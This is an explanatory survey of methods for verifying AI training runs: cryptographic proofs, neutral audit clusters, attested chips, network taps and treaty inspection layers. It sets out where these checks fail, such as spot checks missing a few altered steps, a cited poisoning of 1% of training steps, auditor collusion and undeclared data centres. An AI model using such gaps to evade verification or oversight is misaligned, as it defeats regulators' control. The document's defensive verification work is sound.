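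A score can reveal large failures. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical texts reduced a model's average error on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who accepted only errors below 1.1 could tell whether a model had received roughly this much specialised training. But this test, like others of a finished model, could miss a trainer that skipped the last tenth of the run. For each new task, the auditor also needs separate trial runs to decide which range of errors is reasonable.

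This proof is useful when the weights are secret and somebody wants to know that a test score belongs to one particular model, rather than to a better one that the trainer used only for the test. A start-up that receives the model file doesn't need the proof, because it can run the test itself. The proven score belongs to a copy of the model whose weights the trainer has rounded to whole numbers.

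### Answering later questions about a proved run

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system for proving both that a model was trained as claimed and the answers to later questions about its data and weights. The trainer commits to each training example, proves every training step, with the examples in an order drawn from public random numbers, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. Later, a user can send any question that a program can answer from the data and the weights. The trainer runs the program privately and publishes the answer with a proof that the program used the same data and weights as the training run.

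The ZkAudit paper describes a method that keeps the data and weights hidden and makes only the network's structure public. Liang and colleagues describe ZkAudit differently, as a method in which an outsider sees or repeats the training.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At the highest precision, the classifiers' accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training on three image datasets. At 328 seconds per image, proving one pass through the smallest dataset, 1,020 pictures of flowers, would take about 93 hours.

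The researchers ran the full training and estimated what the proofs would cost on rented computers. They also priced several audits:

| Question | What the trainer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| How highly does the recommender rank a certain film? | 600 random comparisons, for an error of at most 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, more precisely | 14,979 random comparisons, for an error of at most 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
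| How would different training have changed the recommendations? | Two complete training runs and a comparison | $8,456 |
| Does the flower set contain pictures similar to a rights holder's? | A comparison with every picture in the set | $108 |

The numbers of comparisons correspond to 90% confidence. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is 0.07% of the average cost of auditing a large American company's accounts. But the recommender learned from only 900,188 film ratings, and a large company's recommender would cost far more to prove.

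In the copyright audit, the trainer answers a question about the pictures it committed to, and the proof of training shows that the model came from those pictures. Without that proof, a trainer could answer the question about a harmless dataset that it never used. Measuring how well a model predicts a text gives weaker evidence about its training data, because a model can predict an ordinary text well without having seen it.

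Even with the link, the answer is only as good as the program that produces it. In the copyright audit, the program reduces each picture to a list of numbers and checks that the lists are far enough apart. Someone has to choose how to compute these numbers and how far apart is enough. A trainer can also refuse to answer, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect it to refuse if the answer would reveal the training data, so a regulator would need rules about which questions a trainer has to answer.

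ZkAudit makes later audits affordable, but the trainer must first prove the whole training run, which is not yet practical for a large language model.

### Proving random parts of a very large run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen parts of training runs as large as that of Llama 3.1 405B. Their system exists only as a design with some measurements.

Before training, the trainer writes a specification that lists every operation in a training step, the number formats, the order of additions and the rules for choosing batches. The trainer publishes one hash that commits to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves one complete training step on them. The proof shows that the trainer's machines can carry out the specification, which stays secret.

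During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes these hashes as a chain. Because the trainer computes the hashes itself, it could in principle publish consistent hashes for work its machines never did. A separate device therefore records and hashes the traffic between the machines. The auditor can own this device, or the trainer can use a network card that signs its own records. The card is easier to install, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

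At the end, the auditor signs the last link of the chain, which freezes the record. It then reveals a random seed that it committed to before the run. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the trainer has to prove. The trainer loads the stored weights, repeats the chosen calculations on its GPUs and proves that each number matches the published hash, follows from its inputs and, if it crossed the network, appears in the device's record.

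The trainer fails the audit if it can't reproduce a sampled step, so it must be able to reproduce any step the auditor might choose. One copy of the weights takes up 810 GB, so storing the weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 TB, and storing them from all 100,000 steps of a run would take 81,000 TB. The trainer can instead replay older steps from a checkpoint, or the auditor can draw its samples at intervals during the run.

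### Using the GPU's own number format

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic instead of converting the training to scaled whole numbers. The proof system splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and expresses the rounding rules as equations between them.

This rules out the fast check of a matrix product at a random point, because that check blends rows and columns, which changes the order of the additions. With rounded numbers, a correct product could fail the check. The trainer therefore has to prove individual entries of the result by repeating their sums in the original order.

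In one typical matrix product from Llama 3.1 405B, each entry is a sum of 16,384 products. At an estimated 90 equations for every multiplication and addition, checking a single entry takes about 1.5 million equations. The result has 33.6 million entries, so checking all of them would take about 50 trillion equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking 4,605 random entries instead, which would take about 7 billion.

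### What 4,605 samples can miss

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose this number so that a fault in 1% of the entries would almost never escape. If a fraction $f$ of the entries is false, the chance that $k$ random samples miss them all is $(1-f)^k$, as in a spot check of training steps. Their figure for 1% is correct, but the protection weakens quickly for smaller faults:

| False entries | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
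|---|---|
| 1% | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| One entry out of 33.6 million | 99.99% |

If 0.01% of the entries were faulty instead of 1%, the trainer would have to prove about 460,000 entries, a hundred times as many, for the fault to be detected as reliably.

The table's figures also apply only if the auditor checks the right matrix product in the right step, so the figure of 10⁻²⁰ describes a single matrix product and not the whole run. A step of Llama 3.1 405B contains more than 2,600 such products, and the example run has 100,000 steps. In their security analysis, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the auditor samples 1,000 steps. If 1% of all steps are false, the chance of sampling none of them is about 0.004%. If only one step is false, the chance of missing it is 99%.

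Their cost estimate relies on a much smaller sample. Proving a complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Their example audit includes only ten complete steps, plus 10,000 checks of single operations and 600 checks of one to six layers. It costs $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training run. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten complete proofs would have a 90% chance of missing them all. The smaller checks improve the odds of detection only if they cover an operation that the fault affected. Proving 1,000 complete steps would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget.

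Su and colleagues made a model give a chosen wrong answer by altering only 1% of a run's steps. An audit with 1,000 fully proved steps would almost certainly catch a change to that share of the steps if it affected enough of the numbers in each one, but the cheaper example audit might not. If only a few steps are altered, an audit can miss them just as an ordinary spot check can, even though every proof the client receives is mathematically sound. The network recording doesn't solve this problem because it is meant to expose steps that never took place.

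The design works much better for claims about compute. The trainer declares in advance a limit on the total number of operations, and each proof includes a running total. A trainer that exceeds the limit has to use a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared, and each of these leaves many traces. A larger model has a Merkle tree of a different shape, and extra steps show up in the network record. If the trainer used ten times the declared amount of data, checking the inputs of two random steps would reveal it with 99% probability. If it used 10% more than declared, the auditor would need to check 49 steps for the same probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit limited to compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

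### Measurements, estimates and forecasts

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total slowdown for the trainer at 2% to 10%, but they measured only part of it. The table shows the basis for their main figures.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Deterministic software slows training by 1.6% to 8.2% | Measurement with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs |
| Hashing adds 0.5% to 1.5% | Target for an improved hashing program; the current one adds 1.6% to 3.3% |
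| A multiplication and addition needs 90 equations | Estimate, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| A GPU proves a million equations per second | Assumption based on existing proof software, possibly optimistic |
| A proof of concept is possible in about 36 months | Forecast that depends on progress in several fields at once |

With the current hashing program, the total would be 3.2% to 11.5%, and tensor parallelism could raise it further.

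The researchers list thirteen open problems and consider three critical. Engineers would need a faster deterministic program for attention. They would also need a reliable way to match the recorded network traffic with the numbers in the model, since NVIDIA's communication software arranges the data differently depending on its settings. The third and riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the method that computes the gradients. If this turned out to be impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the protocol.

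The zero-knowledge proofs in zkDL, Kaizen and zkLoRA all include the backward pass for models with at least 10 million parameters. This conflicts with Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' statement that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation with a million parameters or more.

The detailed description of the open problem claims only that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point format. This appears to be right, because the earlier systems that contradict the broader claim all used whole-number arithmetic and trained either image classifiers or add-ons. As a first goal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a language model with a million parameters (Llama 3.1 405B has 405,000 times as many) whose proved gradients match the GPU's results bit for bit.

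Even a finished system would at first cover only the initial training of models that use all their weights for every token. Many leading models use only some of their weights for each token, and developers then improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave both for later, along with training spread over several data centres.

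### What the auditor still has to do

All these methods need someone other than the trainer to make certain decisions, but that person needs less access than an auditor who repeats the training.

| Method | The auditor's task | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run | Carries out the training again | Weights, data and random seeds |
| zkLLMPoT | Chooses the measure, the accepted range and the test texts | Network structure and score |
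| ZkAudit | Writes the question | Network structure and answer |
| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Chooses the sample, owns the recording device and signs the record | Hashes and the length of the run |

With a cryptographic proof, the trainer no longer has to rely on the auditor to keep its weights secret. If the auditor publishes its questions and the trainer's proofs, anyone can check them, so the auditor also can't reject a valid proof without others noticing.

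But the auditor can spoil the check before the proof begins by showing the trainer the test texts in advance, accepting too wide a range of scores or revealing the seed before the record is complete. The proof would still be valid. Liang and colleagues assume an auditor that may try to learn the trainer's secrets but follows the protocol and reports the result correctly. An auditor that the trainer chooses and pays has an incentive to break the protocol or misreport the result.

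Public random numbers can replace the auditor's secret seed, which removes one opportunity for collusion. Somebody still has to judge what to test, including whether a set of algebra questions represents what pupils will ask, or whether two pictures are similar enough to count as a copy. But anyone can read the test and criticise it without access to the model.

The recording device is harder to trust. When each machine stores only part of a model, the machines constantly send one another their shares of the weights, so the device handles the data that the proofs are supposed to protect. The trainer has to be sure that the device keeps only hashes, and the auditor has to be sure that the trainer hasn't tampered with it. The security analysis assumes that the device's secret key stays hidden from the auditor, and it does not cover a device that is compromised or colludes with the trainer.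 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope for a device with a published, mathematically verified design that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second, but nobody has built one yet.

Two rival governments could generate the seed together. Agreeing on the device would be much harder, because each would have to let equipment approved by its rival read the traffic inside its most important data centres.

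## Checking a run without seeing its weights and data

An auditor who replays training needs the weights, data and code, which the trainer most wants to keep secret. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes audits by people as requiring "some access and trust". A confidentiality agreement is probably enough between a start-up and its trainer. Rival companies can sue each other over a leak, but the competitor would still know how the model was trained. Rival states can't rely on lawsuits because they have no court that both would obey.

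States have shared some military secrets to make treaties work. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Sharing a list of data centres would be comparable. Handing over a model's weights would be a much larger concession, because the rival could then use the model.

A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would avoid the conflict, but it takes too much computation to be practical for a large model. Methods that need less computation give the weights and data to a machine that reports only the result of the check. Both sides then have to trust the machine, or at least whoever built and guards it.

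### A neutral cluster that reports pass or fail

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a small computing cluster that both the trainer and the auditor trust. The trainer first sends the auditor only hashes of its training record. The auditor chooses the intervals to check and enters their hashes into the cluster. The trainer then loads the files themselves, and the cluster checks them against the hashes, replays the intervals, and reports only "passed" or "failed".

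If the record passes, the auditor can have the cluster run other programs on it. One might measure how much of the data deals with software exploits, and another might test the finished model.

A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too little to copy the start-up's 140 gigabytes of Llama weights. But a single answer can still reveal a secret, such as whether the data includes a certain customer's documents, so the trainer needs some control over the questions. However, a trainer that sees all the questions in advance can prepare for them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the test questions hidden but restricting what a test program can do. For example, the program might be allowed to run the model but not to read individual weights.

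Fixed tests also can't follow up on a surprising result. A human inspector could, but would learn more of the trainer's secrets from each intermediate result. Baker and colleagues consider using an AI system as the inspector, since its memory can be wiped afterwards, but they don't know when such systems will be reliable enough.

A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could guard it together. In the joint version that Baker and colleagues describe, the auditor's side supplies and operates the computers, while the trainer controls the room around them. The trainer cuts off outside connections, blocks radio signals and stops anyone from carrying out a storage device. It doesn't have to trust the auditor's computers, because even one designed to leak data couldn't send anything out of the room. Somebody could still bribe a guard, but the trainer already accepts that risk in its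 own data centres.

Checking is harder if the auditor needs the trainer's type of GPU to reproduce the results. If the trainer and auditor belong to rival states, the manufacturer may be on the trainer's side, so the auditor can't be sure that the chips compute correctly. The auditor could ask the trainer to convert its code for other hardware, then check whether the results roughly agree. It could also simulate the GPU in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip.

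Even with the data kept secret, the cluster checks only a sample, so it can miss a brief change, as any spot check can. Shavit doesn't estimate the system's total overhead but expects trainers to accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

Shavit's cluster is a proposal, and Baker and colleagues still listed building one as an open task in 2025. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), describes a scheme that combines a mutually verified data centre with special monitoring hardware, and says this kind of verification is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

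### Processors that sign their own reports

Attested hardware could remove the need for a neutral site, because the processor keeps the files secret and produces a signed report of its work. When the machine starts, a feature called secure boot checks that the system software carries an approved signature and blocks any other software. The trainer and the auditor then send their files in encrypted form, and only one program on that processor can unlock them. Both sides can read the program's code beforehand. When the program finishes, the processor signs the result with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone can use the matching public key to check which program produced the result. The industry calls this combination of isolation and signed reports Confidential Computing.

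The program could be a replay, as in the system by Jin and colleagues, or the training itself. In the second case, the report would link the hash of the weights to the hashes of the code and data that produced them. It would cover every training step, so nobody would have to repeat any, and the start-up could check the report's signature on a laptop.

A regulator also needs to know that the trainer hasn't withheld reports on other runs. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which secure boot forces every chip to log all its work. But the system software would have to recognise weights and data in the chip's memory even if the trainer had disguised them, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

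By 2025, NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google had each introduced a version of Confidential Computing for AI chips or announced plans for one. In a pilot project, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used the technology to run confidential safety tests on AI models. Running these tests is a much smaller job than training a model.

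Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of high-performance chips, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could also break the current versions. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The client also has to trust the chip maker to design the isolation correctly, protect the signing keys and approve only trustworthy system software. The start-up can probably accept this, since a company like NVIDIA has no reason to help a trainer cheat on a $10,000 order. A Chinese inspector checking an American company would have to trust American chip designers, whom the US government could pressure. An American inspector in China would have the same problem with Huawei.

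Shavit would not rely on signed reports alone if the chips belong to a powerful state, because the state can tamper with them in its own buildings. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the chips, since tampering usually causes damage that is very hard to hide.

### When neither side trusts the other's chips

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also posted the draft on the online forum LessWrong so readers could point out mistakes. According to the draft, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore uses its own computers, and the two sides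 compare the results.

The monitored machines are in a sealed unit, and every connection to the outside passes through a network tap, which copies the traffic on the inspecting state's behalf. The tap can't be reprogrammed, and it sends out only hashes of what it records. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives both sides the same signal, so the trainer can compute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The trainer also stores the traffic, with a list of what each part was for.

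Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the traffic they were computed from. The trainer takes this data to a sealed room in the same data centre. The room contains three small clusters, one trusted by the trainer, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation that the trainer says produced it, and determines whether the agreement allows that computation. If all three clusters produce the same result, it leaves the room and both sides receive it. Otherwise, no result is released.

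The clusters need powerful processors, which are too complex to inspect fully. Each side therefore controls its processors with a small, simple computer. This computer gives them the inputs to a computation but not the result the trainer claimed, so a compromised processor can't just return that result.

Both sides still have to trust the splitters and other simple optical parts. A splitter is little more than two glass fibres fused together, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

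Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. Many of the parts are already on sale. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap and record its network traffic. But engineers have yet to test the complete system, and security experts have yet to attack it.

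The draft's worked example follows a single request to a finished model. A few hundred processors can answer such requests as a self-contained unit, so the tap mainly has to record text going in and out. Large training runs are harder to monitor because thousands of processors constantly exchange gradients. The inspecting state would have to seal the whole training cluster as one unit or tap its fastest internal connections. Cankaya thinks taps on these connections could probably record only random samples, and it is an open question whether they can do so quickly and at a realistic cost.

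The three clusters should also use different hardware, so that one flaw can't affect them all. The two sides would then need software like RepOps or an agreed tolerance to compare the clusters' results.

### Who could leak or falsify

The table compares these arrangements with an ordinary replay.

| Arrangement | What the auditor or inspecting state learns | Who could leak secrets | Who could falsify the result |
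|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | Weights, data and code for the replayed steps | The auditor | The auditor, unless a referee checks its evidence |
| Neutral cluster | Hashes, and pass or fail | Whoever guards the exits | Whoever supplies or operates the computers |
| Attested hardware | The signed output of an agreed program | The chip maker, or someone who breaks the chip's protection | The same parties |
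| Cankaya's draft | Hashes and an agreed verdict | Inspectors or guards who break the rules | Nobody, unless they control all three clusters |

In Cankaya's system, the trainer can't obtain a false pass without corrupting the inspecting state's own cluster. But either side can block a result by making its cluster disagree. This can also leak information, because if the inspecting state's cluster deliberately fails when it finds a certain fact in the data, the inspecting state learns one bit from the missing verdict. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many such failures they will tolerate before they investigate.

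### Six layers of checks for an international agreement

Baker and colleagues doubt that a treaty should depend on any single technology. After a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, they group the possible methods into six layers:

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Usable soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign reports on the work they have done | No, they need much stronger security |
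| Network taps | Recorded traffic doesn't match the declared run | No, suitable devices and analysis methods are missing |
| Analogue sensors | Chips use more power than the declared runs need | No, and they also need trusted clusters to replay parts of the runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Employees contradict one another or reveal something by accident | Yes |
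| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence through informants or intercepted messages | Yes, states already do this |

A complete verification layer would have to confirm that declared runs took place as described, that their models and data followed the rules, that known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there were no hidden data centres. A violator will look for the weakest of these checks, so three strong checks don't make up for a weak fourth.

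Several imperfect layers can still give good protection. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and work independently, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. That may overstate their independence when a state controls its chip makers, data centres and their staff, because it could weaken several layers at once.

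Only the three layers that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. A whistleblower programme could let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, give them regular meetings with inspectors and pay rewards for true reports. Inspectors would ask only about agreed subjects, to protect secrets.

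A government could respond by limiting the forbidden work to a small, carefully chosen group and watching its members closely. Such a group could need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Nobody knows how likely a whistleblower is to come forward, so the chance of detection through these layers can't be stated as it can for a spot check. But they make the technical layers harder to cheat, because secretly changing a chip's design, for example, would normally involve many employees and several levels of approval.

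Baker and colleagues mainly consider jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The start-up's order, a few days of fine-tuning on 64 GPUs, is far smaller.

### Fraud or a fault

A failed check doesn't show why it failed. A replay may differ from the record because the trainer lied, a hardware fault changed a number, or the checking software made an error. Cankaya warns that cheating becomes safer if the parties excuse every mismatch as a technical fault, but that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if they treat every mismatch as a violation.

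False alarms can easily outnumber detected violations. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 runs are dishonest and the check catches five of them. If 1% of the 990 honest runs also fail, about 10 of the 15 failed runs will be honest. An inspector who knows only that a run failed should therefore assume it was probably honest and investigate further.

A neutral cluster makes this harder because it reports so little. The parties could agree beforehand to release more information in stages. After a first failure, the cluster might replay the same interval on other machines. If the mismatch remains, the cluster could reveal its size and the interval where it occurred, and the trainer could provide the machine's error history. Inspectors would see the weights or data only if these steps didn't explain the mismatch.

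Baker and colleagues suggest that states escalate their checks in a similar way. The inspecting state first asks for an explanation and then investigates the specific problem. If doubts remain, it can demand closer monitoring in that area, a temporary shutdown of the computers involved or a partial penalty. Cankaya adds that the parties should test the system before they rely on it, to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them.

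Some failures need less interpretation. If the trainer can't produce data that matches a hash it has accepted, it fails Cankaya's check, whatever the reason. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. An agreement could make missing records a violation, so that a trainer gains nothing by losing them.

Even proving that a record is false doesn't show who is responsible. A data centre's customer may have deceived the operator, or a government may have ordered a company to lie. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Those that failed to report them would share the blame.

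### Runs that nobody declared

The start-up only needs to know how its own tutor was trained, but a regulator or treaty partner also needs to know what else the trainer has done. Shavit warns that a company could publish hashes of all its declared training records and still have trained other models in secret.

To find undeclared runs on known chips, Shavit proposes that each chip save a copy of the weights in its memory at random times and log the copy's hash. Inspectors later read the logs of randomly chosen chips. For every hash they find, the trainer must supply a training record that leads to those weights.

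Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100 GPUs and secretly uses 314 of them for a year. At full speed, they could perform about 10²⁵ operations beyond the permitted limit. If each GPU saves its weights every ten days on average, about 95% of the 314 will have done so at least once within 30 days. A randomly chosen GPU then has a 0.314% × 0.95 = 0.298% chance of containing evidence. The chance that $n$ inspections find some is

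$$1-(1-0.00298)^n$$

which reaches 90% at about 771 inspections a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that took about a thirtieth of the computation, inspectors would need to check about 24,300 of the 100,000 GPUs every year. The method therefore works much better for very large runs.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. This estimate is probably out of date, since NVIDIA alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to a study that Baker and colleagues cite. The chips also can't easily detect whether they are being used for training or for other work, such as climate simulations. Until they can, owners will have to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee won't cover those.

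*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, instead describes a way to limit how much data an undeclared computation could send out. All traffic from the machines passes through a device that records commitments to it. The trainer then has to show that randomly chosen outputs are close to what a permitted computation would have produced from the recorded inputs. A closer match leaves less room for hidden data. If only a kilobyte per second could leave unnoticed, sending out a 140-gigabyte model would take more than four years. The limit would not stop an owner from using an undeclared model only on the monitored machines, because the model would not have to be sent out.

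None of this helps if inspectors don't know that a data centre exists, as a reader pointed out on the LessWrong page for Cankaya's draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. Cankaya agreed but considered the problem outside the draft's scope and thought it needed a political solution more than a technical one.

Shavit proposes tracking every advanced chip from the factory to its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips, so inspectors could count the chips there. They would then record each sale in a register and check at random that the chips were still at their listed locations. The register would be incomplete from the start, because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and governments may be unable to find many of them.

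Satellite images could reveal some hidden data centres, but a government could build one underground or underwater. Training can also be spread over many small sites, which are harder to see from above. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might still find such sites, since people have to build, supply and run them.
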